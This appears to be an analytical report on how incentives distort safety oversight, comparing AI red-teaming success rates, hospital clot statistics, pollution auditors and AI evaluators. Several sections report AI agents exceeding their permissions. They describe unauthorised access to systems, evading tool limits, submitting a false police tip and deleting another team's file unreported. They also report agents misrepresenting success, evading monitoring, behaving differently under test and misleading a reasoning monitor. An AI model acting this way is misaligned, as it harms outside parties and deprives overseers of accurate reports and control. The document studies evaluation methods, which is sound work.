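| OpenAI safety bounty, 2026 | Hijacked agents, other material harm by agents, leaks of company information | Jailbreaks | OpenAI's bounty teams |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2026 | A universal jailbreak on set questions | Other subjects | OpenAI |
| Google AI bounty, 2025 | Security flaws and abuse risks | Jailbreaks, alignment issues | A single Google panel |
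| Gray Swan agent challenge, 2025 | Number of breaks, first breaks, wrongful refusals | Behaviour outside five set categories | British and American government institutes |

### What an attack success rate measures

Companies and researchers often summarize red-teaming results with an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks judged successful. The rate depends on which attacks the testers attempt, how many tries each one gets, who judges the responses and what the judge counts as success.

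The number of tries can change the figure enormously. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time. The chance that it works at least once in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64.

A tester who tries each attack once will report a success rate of about 2%. A tester who tries each attack 50 times and counts any success will report about 64% for the same system, and both reports will be accurate. A month-long contest described in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* produced a similar gap. Entrants made more than two million attempts and caused about 60,000 violations of the agents' rules, or roughly 3%. The speaker also reported a 100% success rate, because every agent had failed at least once.

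The calculation assumes that every attack has the same 2% chance. An average of 2% could also mean that one attack in 50 always works and the rest never do, in which case extra tries would not raise the rate. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 attacks 50 times each to see which pattern held. Many attacks almost never worked, but a smaller group worked much more often. A single try of each attack would have given a similar average without showing which ones were reliable.

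The number of tries also matters for OpenAI's rule that a hijack must work half the time. An attack that works 2% of the time would hijack about 20 agents if used against 1,000. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 critique, argues on similar grounds that the threshold is far too high. OpenAI has a practical case for it, though, because engineers cannot easily fix a fault they cannot reproduce. The critique also notes that the programme had rewarded only six reports and that recent payouts averaged $250, the minimum. Strict judging could explain this, but the more likely explanation, according to the critique, is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust.

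*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, such as the chance of success on a single try in both cases, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

They show how a published comparison of two attack methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%, broke the first condition. For the first method, the testers generated 392 responses to each harmful request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they judged a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

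Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without any attack method. When they repeated each request 50 times, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached an 88% success rate on that model, also over about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the method's apparent success may have come from repetition.

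The second condition fails if the requests are not harmful. That earlier study used 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' rules, but one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study reported success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten political requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

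It can also fail because of the judge, which is often another AI model. If *a* is the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

reported rate = *ha* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and wrongly labels 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

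These problems matter less when a company only wants to know whether a weakness exists. One real success settles that question, whatever the rate.

### What research papers count as success

Judging whether an attack succeeded requires a definition of harm, and many researchers do not write one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the automated evaluator.

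Evaluators can disagree even about simple cases. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to write fake news, produces an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered car and notes that the story is false. An evaluator that looks only for refusals counts this as a successful attack, but a person might decide the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two older models. The evaluators put the success rate at 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that a human reader had judged to be real successes.

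One evaluator gave the first model a success rate of 4.4% and the second 1.9%. Another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, reversing the order. The human reader found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Many of the extra successes counted by the second evaluator were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

One person made all the human judgments, and the experiment used one set of English requests, so the results are weak evidence of how large the disagreement usually is. They do show that a tester can change a success rate, and sometimes the ranking of two models, without changing the attacks.

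### Opposite incentives, similar searches

Outside attackers usually gain from a high success rate, which can win them a prize, help them publish a new method or help their employer sell protection against attacks. An internal team close to a launch may prefer a low rate, because a high one could delay the release. In the example of the 2% attack, the outsiders could report 64% and the insiders 2% without either group falsifying anything.

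Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues argued in 2025 that red-teamers employed by a developer may hold shares in it and want to avoid interfering with a release. They offered no data on whether such people find fewer flaws, so the claim that internal teams are less rigorous is an inference from their incentives. Internal teams also have a reason to be thorough, since a flaw they miss may embarrass both them and the company after launch.

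Both groups have a reason to repeat familiar attacks. *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks transferred to other agents, depending on the model. An outsider paid for each break can therefore often earn more by trying an old attack on a new target than by looking for a new kind of weakness. An internal team already has tests for familiar attacks, along with results from earlier models. These attacks may also produce a reassuringly low success rate if the developer has already trained the model to resist them. As in the multitask model, time spent on familiar attacks reduces the time left for work that earns less credit, which here is the search for unfamiliar weaknesses.

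Contest rules can make this worse. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, used each entrant's success rate to break ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. Failed attempts carried no other penalty, but an entrant near the top had a reason to avoid attacks that were unlikely to work.

Contest rules can also encourage varied attacks. On its *Agent Red Teaming* page, Gray Swan promised new target behaviours every week. A prize for the first break of a particular kind also gives entrants a reason to try something different, because it pays nothing for the second. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* page describes a small contest at the 2025 hacker conference, with four $250 prizes for the attacks that a panel found most interesting. A panel can reward originality that a count of successful attacks would miss, but entrants then depend on the panel's taste.

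Organisers can also direct attention to more serious failures by defining success more strictly. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, aiming to take control of an agent without its user noticing. AI companies helped to design the contest, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper on it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

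### Dangers with no winning attack

To earn a reward, a red-teamer normally has to submit a specific failure, such as a forbidden answer or a harmful action by an agent. Some dangers never appear in a single output or action, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, or slight distortions in a model's advice to millions of people, where the harm is visible only in total. A red-teamer competing for a place on a leaderboard, with only a week to work, has little reason to study either.

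Attack-based rewards also tend to miss dangerous behaviour that no user provokes, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's safety bounty might pay for reports of such behaviour in a public product if they showed material harm, but outsiders had no access to the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in.

The 2026 critique of bounties recommends paying for evidence of scheming, such as a model trying to blackmail its user. This would help, but outsiders would still see only the behaviour of released models. Embedded assessors and internal monitoring teams are better placed to find other evidence of scheming. The gap in red-teamers' rewards is therefore most dangerous when a company treats a low attack success rate as evidence that a model is safe in general.

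### Rewarding red-teamers for beating every safeguard

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest a better way to reward red-teamers when a company wants to show that its safeguards would stop a novice from using a model to cause large-scale harm. In their hypothetical example, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers past all the safeguards, including the model's refusals, the filters that monitor conversations and the threat of an account ban. The company records how many requests each person fulfils and how long it takes.

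Time is easier to connect to risk than a success rate is. Suppose a novice needs *r* answers and can make use of *Q* answers a day. With safeguards in place, the project takes

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days,

where *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading the safeguards. A novice who needs 60 answers and can use three a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If evading them costs an extra day for each answer, the project takes 80 days, and many people would give up. If the novice can find a universal jailbreak in 10 days and use it for every answer, the project takes only 30.

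Recording how long an attack takes also separates systems that a pass-or-fail result would score the same. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, some open Chinese models failed within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled attackers could usually break them within about a day.

Under the proposal, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, while outsiders in a bounty programme earn money only for requests they fulfil. Contractors should not own shares in the company or stand to gain much from the model's release. The company stops using contractors who do much worse than the others, partly so that contractors don't get bored and give up the search.

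Paying red-teamers for successful attacks removes much of the incentive to report a low success rate. They get no credit for getting past a refusal if another safeguard then blocks the answer. Red-teaming continues for months after release while the company fixes the weaknesses they report, so they cannot keep earning from the same one.

Red-teamers could still concentrate on the easiest requests. Clymer and colleagues therefore describe a variation that scores them by the number of requests they fulfil in their weakest category. Someone who had fulfilled twelve requests in one category, two in another and none in a third would score zero, and a thirteenth success in the first category would not change that. This makes sense if a criminal would need answers from all three categories, but if one were enough to cause harm, the score would hide a serious weakness.

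The proposal describes a hypothetical company, and Clymer and colleagues have not tested whether these rewards make people find more attacks. They accept that the risk estimates would be highly uncertain, and that the method works poorly when a few answers could cause great harm. It covers only deliberate misuse, so red-teamers would still earn nothing for finding slow harms or dangerous behaviour that no user provokes. Dropping the weakest performers could also discourage contractors from spending a month on an unusual idea that might fail. If the whole team finds nothing for a month, the company cannot tell whether its safeguards are strong or its red-teamers have run out of ideas, unless it has planted a weakness for them to find.

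## When looking harder makes the record look worse

Red-teamers can earn money by finding flaws, but a hospital's quality committee may get blamed for finding them, because every complication it uncovers goes into the hospital's own statistics.

### How a committee comes to answer for complications

A hospital's quality committee usually consists of senior doctors, nurses and managers who review what went wrong on the wards and try to stop it happening again. The directors want to know whether the committee's work is succeeding, and they most likely already have the hospital's complication rate.

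In the United States, outsiders also use that rate. *The role of early venous duplex screening* reports that a federal agency introduced Patient Safety Indicators in 2003, which help officials rank surgical programmes and impose financial penalties on hospitals. One of them, PSI-12, counts blood clots around the time of surgery. It relies on the diagnosis codes that hospital staff enter, so a clot that nobody finds does not count.

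A committee that persuades surgeons to scan more patients for clots will raise the recorded clot rate. Those who look harder find more problems and so appear to perform worse, a distortion researchers call surveillance bias.

An invented example shows how looking harder can worsen a hospital's ranking. At each of two hospitals, 20 of every 1,000 surgical patients develop a clot. Hospital A scans 40 patients per 1,000, mostly those with symptoms, and finds 6 of the 20 clots. Hospital B scans 160 per 1,000 and finds 15.

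| Hospital | True clots per 1,000 | Share found | Recorded clots per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| B | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| B after better prevention | 12 | 75% | 9 |
| B after scanning as little as A | 20 | 30% | 6 |

A ranking by recorded clots puts A far ahead, although A's patients are just as likely as B's to develop a clot and less likely to be treated for it. B would have to prevent 60% of its clots to match A's recorded rate. It could also match that rate by scanning less, which would save money but leave another nine patients in every 1,000 with an undetected clot.

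### Scans and recorded clots

Clots are a good test of surveillance bias because many cause no symptoms until they reach the lungs, where they can kill. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, the plan for a study of intensive care patients, cites an earlier study in which trauma patients had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found.

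*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined whether differences in scanning distort the American clot measure. It used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, for 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals after 11 kinds of major operation. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least ordered 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges. The quarter that scanned most ordered 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000 discharges. The recorded clot rate rose from each quarter of hospitals to the next.

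The researchers also gave hospitals a quality score based on their size, accreditations and participation in quality programmes. Hospitals in the top quarter gave the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than those in the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%), but they recorded a third more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who used the clot rate to choose a hospital would tend to avoid those with the highest quality scores.

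The figures on prevention are weaker evidence than they appear. Even if preventive treatment halves a patient's risk, a difference of 2.2 percentage points in its use would lower the clot rate by only about 2%. Other differences between the hospitals could easily hide an effect that small, though the relationship with scanning is much stronger. Both comparisons are between hospitals, so they cannot show how often directors blame a committee for a rising rate, or whether committees search less as a result.

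### Sicker patients as a rival explanation

A hospital might scan more because its patients have more clots. Bilimoria and colleagues tried to account for this with risk adjustment, which compares a hospital's recorded clots with the number expected for similar patients. But insurance claims contain little about how ill a patient was. Large hospitals with many accreditations may attract the most difficult operations, and the adjustment may not fully account for them.

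Risk adjustment can also err the other way. A hospital that tests its patients thoroughly will record more of their other illnesses, which makes them look sicker and raises the expected number of clots. Adjusting for patients' illnesses does not correct for how hard their doctors looked for clots.

The hospitals that scanned least recorded about one clot for every 6 scans, and those that scanned most recorded about one for every 12. If the second group had only had more patients with obvious symptoms, its scans should have found clots about as often as the first group's. The lower rate suggests that these hospitals were also scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot. The comparison is rough because some patients may have had several scans.

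*Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015) tested the relationship in 25,975 surgical patients at 79 American veterans' hospitals. Its outcomes came from clinical data in the veterans' surgical quality programme rather than insurance claims. Hospitals that scanned more again recorded more clots during patients' stays. The correlation was 0.33, so scanning accounted for about 11% of the variation in recorded clots between hospitals.

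In the same study, hospitals that scanned more did not have fewer clots that appeared after patients went home, within 30 days of surgery (the correlation was 0.03). They should have had fewer if the extra scans were catching dangerous clots early, so perhaps many of the extra clots found would never have caused trouble. But there were only 114 clots after discharge, fewer than two per hospital, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

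Hospitals that recorded more clots during the stay also had somewhat more after discharge. Scans on the ward cannot directly increase the number of clots a month later, so some hospitals probably did have more clots and scanned more in response. Surveillance bias makes a high recorded rate hard to interpret, but a hospital cannot dismiss its rate just because it scans more.

The timing of a search also affects the recorded rate. According to *Incidences and variations of hospital acquired venous thromboembolism in Australian hospitals*, rates may be too high if they include clots patients already had on arrival, and too low if they leave out clots diagnosed only after discharge. The first error can be large, since scans before surgery have found clots in 10% of high-risk cancer patients without symptoms. A hospital can protect its figures by scanning such patients early to show that they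 arrived with the clot, whereas a clot first found a week after the operation could count against the hospital.

### Incident reports and candour

Hospitals also ask staff to report errors, injuries and near misses. The number of reports depends on how much goes wrong and on how willing people are to admit it. Reporting can bring blame and extra work, and hospitals in England used to have to finish investigating a serious incident within 60 working days. If a ward's reports double, it may have become twice as dangerous, or its nurses may be less afraid to report.

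The severity of reports can help researchers judge whether harm has increased or staff are reporting more openly. Suppose a ward goes from 100 reports a year to 200. If serious injuries rise from 5 to 10, harm has probably increased. If they stay at 5 and all the new reports concern near misses, it is more likely that staff are reporting more openly, because a near miss is much easier to leave unreported than a serious injury. This check fails if staff also change how they grade severity.

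A better check uses evidence that the reporting staff do not control. The veterans' study did this by following patients after discharge. Researchers can also review a random sample of patient files by the same method each year and compare the errors they find with those staff reported. If the files contain the same number of errors as before but staff report more of them, candour has improved. Autopsies can reveal errors that nobody on the ward noticed, but doctors do not order them for every death, so the cases may not be typical.

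Counts of AI incidents have the same ambiguity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and describes them as "Reports, not verified events." An AI classifier rated 3.4% as severe and nearly 79% as negligible or minor. The project charts the mix of severity by month, which is more informative than the total because the total will rise as more people use agents. Even the mix may mislead, because people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one.

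### Anthropic's search of its own records

AI companies that publish their models' misbehaviour are in a similar position to Hospital B. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts before July 2026. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to look further.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

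The number of known incidents rose from three to four because Anthropic looked in more places, not because Claude's behaviour had become worse. The wider search changed the rate much more, from three in 141,000 transcripts (one in 47,000) to four in 481 million (one in about 120 million). The second rate looks about 2,500 times better, but mainly because the wider search included many transcripts where such an incident was unlikely.

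On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less serious behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

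In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

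The disclosure drew a lot of criticism. Headlines included Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) and Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) said the case had prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. A company that had never searched its transcripts, or had kept the results private, would have avoided all this.

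Much of the criticism was still fair. The police had reason to complain about a false tip and the wait of nearly 12 weeks to hear of it, and neither complaint penalises Anthropic for searching. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgment that little harm resulted. Critics can preserve the incentive to search by distinguishing between how much a company finds and how quickly it warns the people affected.

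The reaction to Anthropic's report is documented, but the idea that such reactions make companies search less, or damage the careers of staff who find problems, is inferred from the incentives. Anthropic has so far moved in the opposite direction and is setting up a regular process for publishing what it finds. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That protects other people's websites but removes the conditions in which many of these actions occurred, so a lower count next year would not show that Claude had become better behaved.

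### Testing every model on the same scenarios

Comparing companies by what they disclose is unreliable because each searches different records in its own way. Even outside audits of a single test can produce very different figures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists three estimates of how often AI models cheat on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench: 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%. The lowest is a share of all logs, while the other two are shares of successful attempts. The audits also covered different models, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the auditors.

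Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December, avoids this problem by running its own tests on every model. Its cheating test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

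Of the 20 models Gray Swan tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both recently published embarrassing accounts of their models' behaviour. The tracker's scenarios overlap only partly with the incidents in those accounts, so the ranking does not refute the criticism, but it suggests that a company's disclosures are a poor guide to how its models compare with others.

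Equal search effort helps for a simple reason. If a model misbehaves in a share *h* of runs, and the tester detects a share *d* of the misbehaviour, then

recorded rate = *h* × *d*.

For two models, the ratio of recorded rates is

(*h*₁ × *d*₁) / (*h*₂ × *d*₂).

If the tester detects the same share for both, *d* cancels out and the ratio is correct, even if nobody knows *d*. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs and another in 40%, and the tester catches half of each model's cheating. The recorded rates will be 5% and 20%, which are both too low but correctly show that the second model cheats four times as often. When companies search their own records, nobody has any reason to expect *d* to be equal.

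Equal effort also removes the penalty for searching. Gray Swan searches for the problems, so an AI company cannot improve its position in the tracker by looking less hard at its own models.

### What fixed scenarios miss

An average over 25 scenarios, like an average attack success rate, can hide which scenarios are dangerous. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score only 4%, so anyone who wanted to use it for that one task would need the results for each scenario.

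Fixed scenarios also cover only situations that somebody thought of. Anthropic admits that when it tested its models before release, it had not anticipated the incidents it found in July. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the model's surroundings were real. When it built one afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A tester who adds a scenario like this also has to run it on older models to keep their scores comparable with those of newer ones.

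The same test may also detect a larger share of misbehaviour in some models than in others. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's environment as simulated. A model that justifies its actions convincingly could therefore have a lower recorded rate of misbehaviour than one that behaves just as badly but justifies itself less well.

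Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in each setting. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results considerably. Because the gap varies between models, a ranking based on tests could differ from one based on real use, even if every model faced the same scenarios.

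Other models may behave better when they detect a test. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company did not establish which way this changed the model's behaviour. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. Gray Swan reduces this risk by keeping its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model could still learn to recognise that kind of test.

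Applying the same search to a sample of real work would cover more of what models do, including situations nobody had to imagine in advance. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In about 2% of sessions the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests. But users give different models different work, and a model that people trust with harder tasks may misbehave more often for that reason. Comparing models this way would require adjusting for task difficulty, which would have the same weaknesses as adjusting for sicker patients in hospitals.

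## When the overseen choose, pay or rate the overseer

An outside tester can run its own scenarios on a public model without asking the developer, but it needs the developer's consent to read company records or examine an unreleased model, and it will need that consent again next time. Commercial auditors have long been in the same position. An auditor who depends on repeat business has to keep the client satisfied, even if nobody measures that satisfaction.

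### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits the factory in three seasons, samples the air and water there, and reports the readings to the state regulator.

Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for filing false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the reports were unreliable. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

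Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They placed 233 factories in it at random, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
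- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about 10 days later.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

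Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the factories that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but about 56% of the independent readings were, so about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

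| Factories | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an auditor assigned | 39% | 14% |

Reporting that a factory had narrowly complied was cheaper than measuring its pollution, and less conspicuous than reporting that it was very clean.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which brought the share of false readings down from 29% to about 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at the factories that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from using more honest firms.

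About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package and made the main comparison while all four were in force, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Other data suggest that the accuracy bonus improved reporting on its own, but the researchers did not randomly assign it separately from the other changes.

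Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work best together. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

Some studies in other fields have examined payment and choice separately. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. Neither study was a randomised experiment,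 but both fit the view that auditors are more lenient when a disappointed client can go elsewhere.

The experiment also relied on the power of Gujarat's regulator to close a factory or cut off its electricity for failing to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the factories in each group submitted no report in a typical year, and the new system did not significantly change that.

### When managers rate their auditors

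Departments may rate the internal auditors who examine them, although the auditors do not depend on those departments to hire them. In the 2015 survey of chief auditors, 38% said their organisations used client satisfaction to judge them. The client is often the manager of the department they have just audited.

One angry manager can pull an audit team's average rating below its target. Suppose managers give a team 4.5 out of 5 on each of 19 audits. In the twentieth, the team finds a serious failure, and the manager responsible for the failure gives the team a 1. Its average falls to about 4.3. If its target was 4.4, the team falls short because it found the failure.

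Auditors do come under pressure to soften their findings. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief auditors in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), and 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding. The survey figure does not show how many complied. Satisfaction scores could plausibly lead auditors to soften findings too, but the survey did not test this. Its result is weak evidence for that effect, because an executive who gives such an order can usually threaten more than a low rating.

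One good reason to ask managers what they think of their auditors is that an auditor nobody will talk to learns little. Files can show that a bank's staff broke a rule 500 times, but the staff are more likely to explain why if they trust the person asking. Auditors also make mistakes, and the people they audit are often the first to notice.

An organisation can get much of this benefit without rewarding leniency. It can ask managers whether the auditor listened and understood their work, and collect their answers before showing them the findings. Managers who later dispute a fact can do so in writing, so the board can see what the auditor changed and why. The board can also rate how useful the findings were, since it has more reason than the managers to want bad news.

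### Regulators who avoid complaints

Companies do not hire the public regulator that oversees them, but they can damage its reputation by complaining. Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) models a regulator on a fixed term who wants to look competent to future employers. The regulated company knows more than the public about whether a decision was right. It publicises mistaken rulings against it and keeps quiet about mistaken rulings in its favour. A regulator who is worried about looking incompetent will therefore favour the company too often, especially on a short term, because the next job search comes sooner.

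A simplified example shows which decisions suffer most. Suppose a regulator thinks an electricity company is overcharging and is right with probability *q*. Cutting the price gains the public one unit if the regulator is right and costs it one unit if not. A publicised mistake also costs the regulator *R* units in damaged career prospects. A regulator who gives equal weight to the public's interest and the damage to their own career will cut the price only if

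*q* − (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)*R* > 0.

At 80% certainty, the regulator acts if *R* is below 3. At 60%, a price cut would still benefit the public on average, but the regulator acts only if *R* is below 0.5. Fear of complaints therefore does the most harm when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete.

Leaver tested the theory on American electricity regulators, whose terms vary in length by state. Shorter terms went with fewer reviews of companies' profits and higher prices for households, as the theory predicted. States did not set term lengths at random, so those with short terms may differ in other ways that affect prices. The data also do not show directly that regulators were trying to avoid complaints.

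Most warnings about advanced AI are suggestive but incomplete. If an evaluator warns of a danger that never appears, the company can point to an obvious mistake, whereas false reassurance may go unnoticed for years. This may make AI evaluators too cautious about raising alarms, but that is only an inference. Evaluators who want a reputation for spotting danger have some incentive to raise alarms too readily.

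### What an AI evaluator could lose

AI companies control what access third-party evaluators get and, in some cases, pay them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it cannot do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

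Permission to publish varies by project. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report but, according to METR, had no editorial control. Later projects at Anthropic had different terms.

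| METR's work with Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of its risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up research, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Internal tools and conversations with staff | No veto, but could require redactions in set categories |

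The set categories for the embedded team include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, but evidence that AI is rapidly speeding up a company's research is important to the public as well as useful to competitors.

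If a company declined to renew an arrangement, evaluators would lose different things. METR's donors could still pay its staff, but METR would lose its free use of the company's models and the private evidence that distinguishes its work from an outsider's. Accenture would lose a paying client. An evaluator that accepts payment in model credits might also have to cut back its other research.

The company would lose less. Anthropic signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so it would face awkward questions if it worked with none. But it could presumably keep that pledge while replacing a tough evaluator with a gentler one.

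*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks is misleading on the point that matters most here, because a bank cannot send its regulator away.

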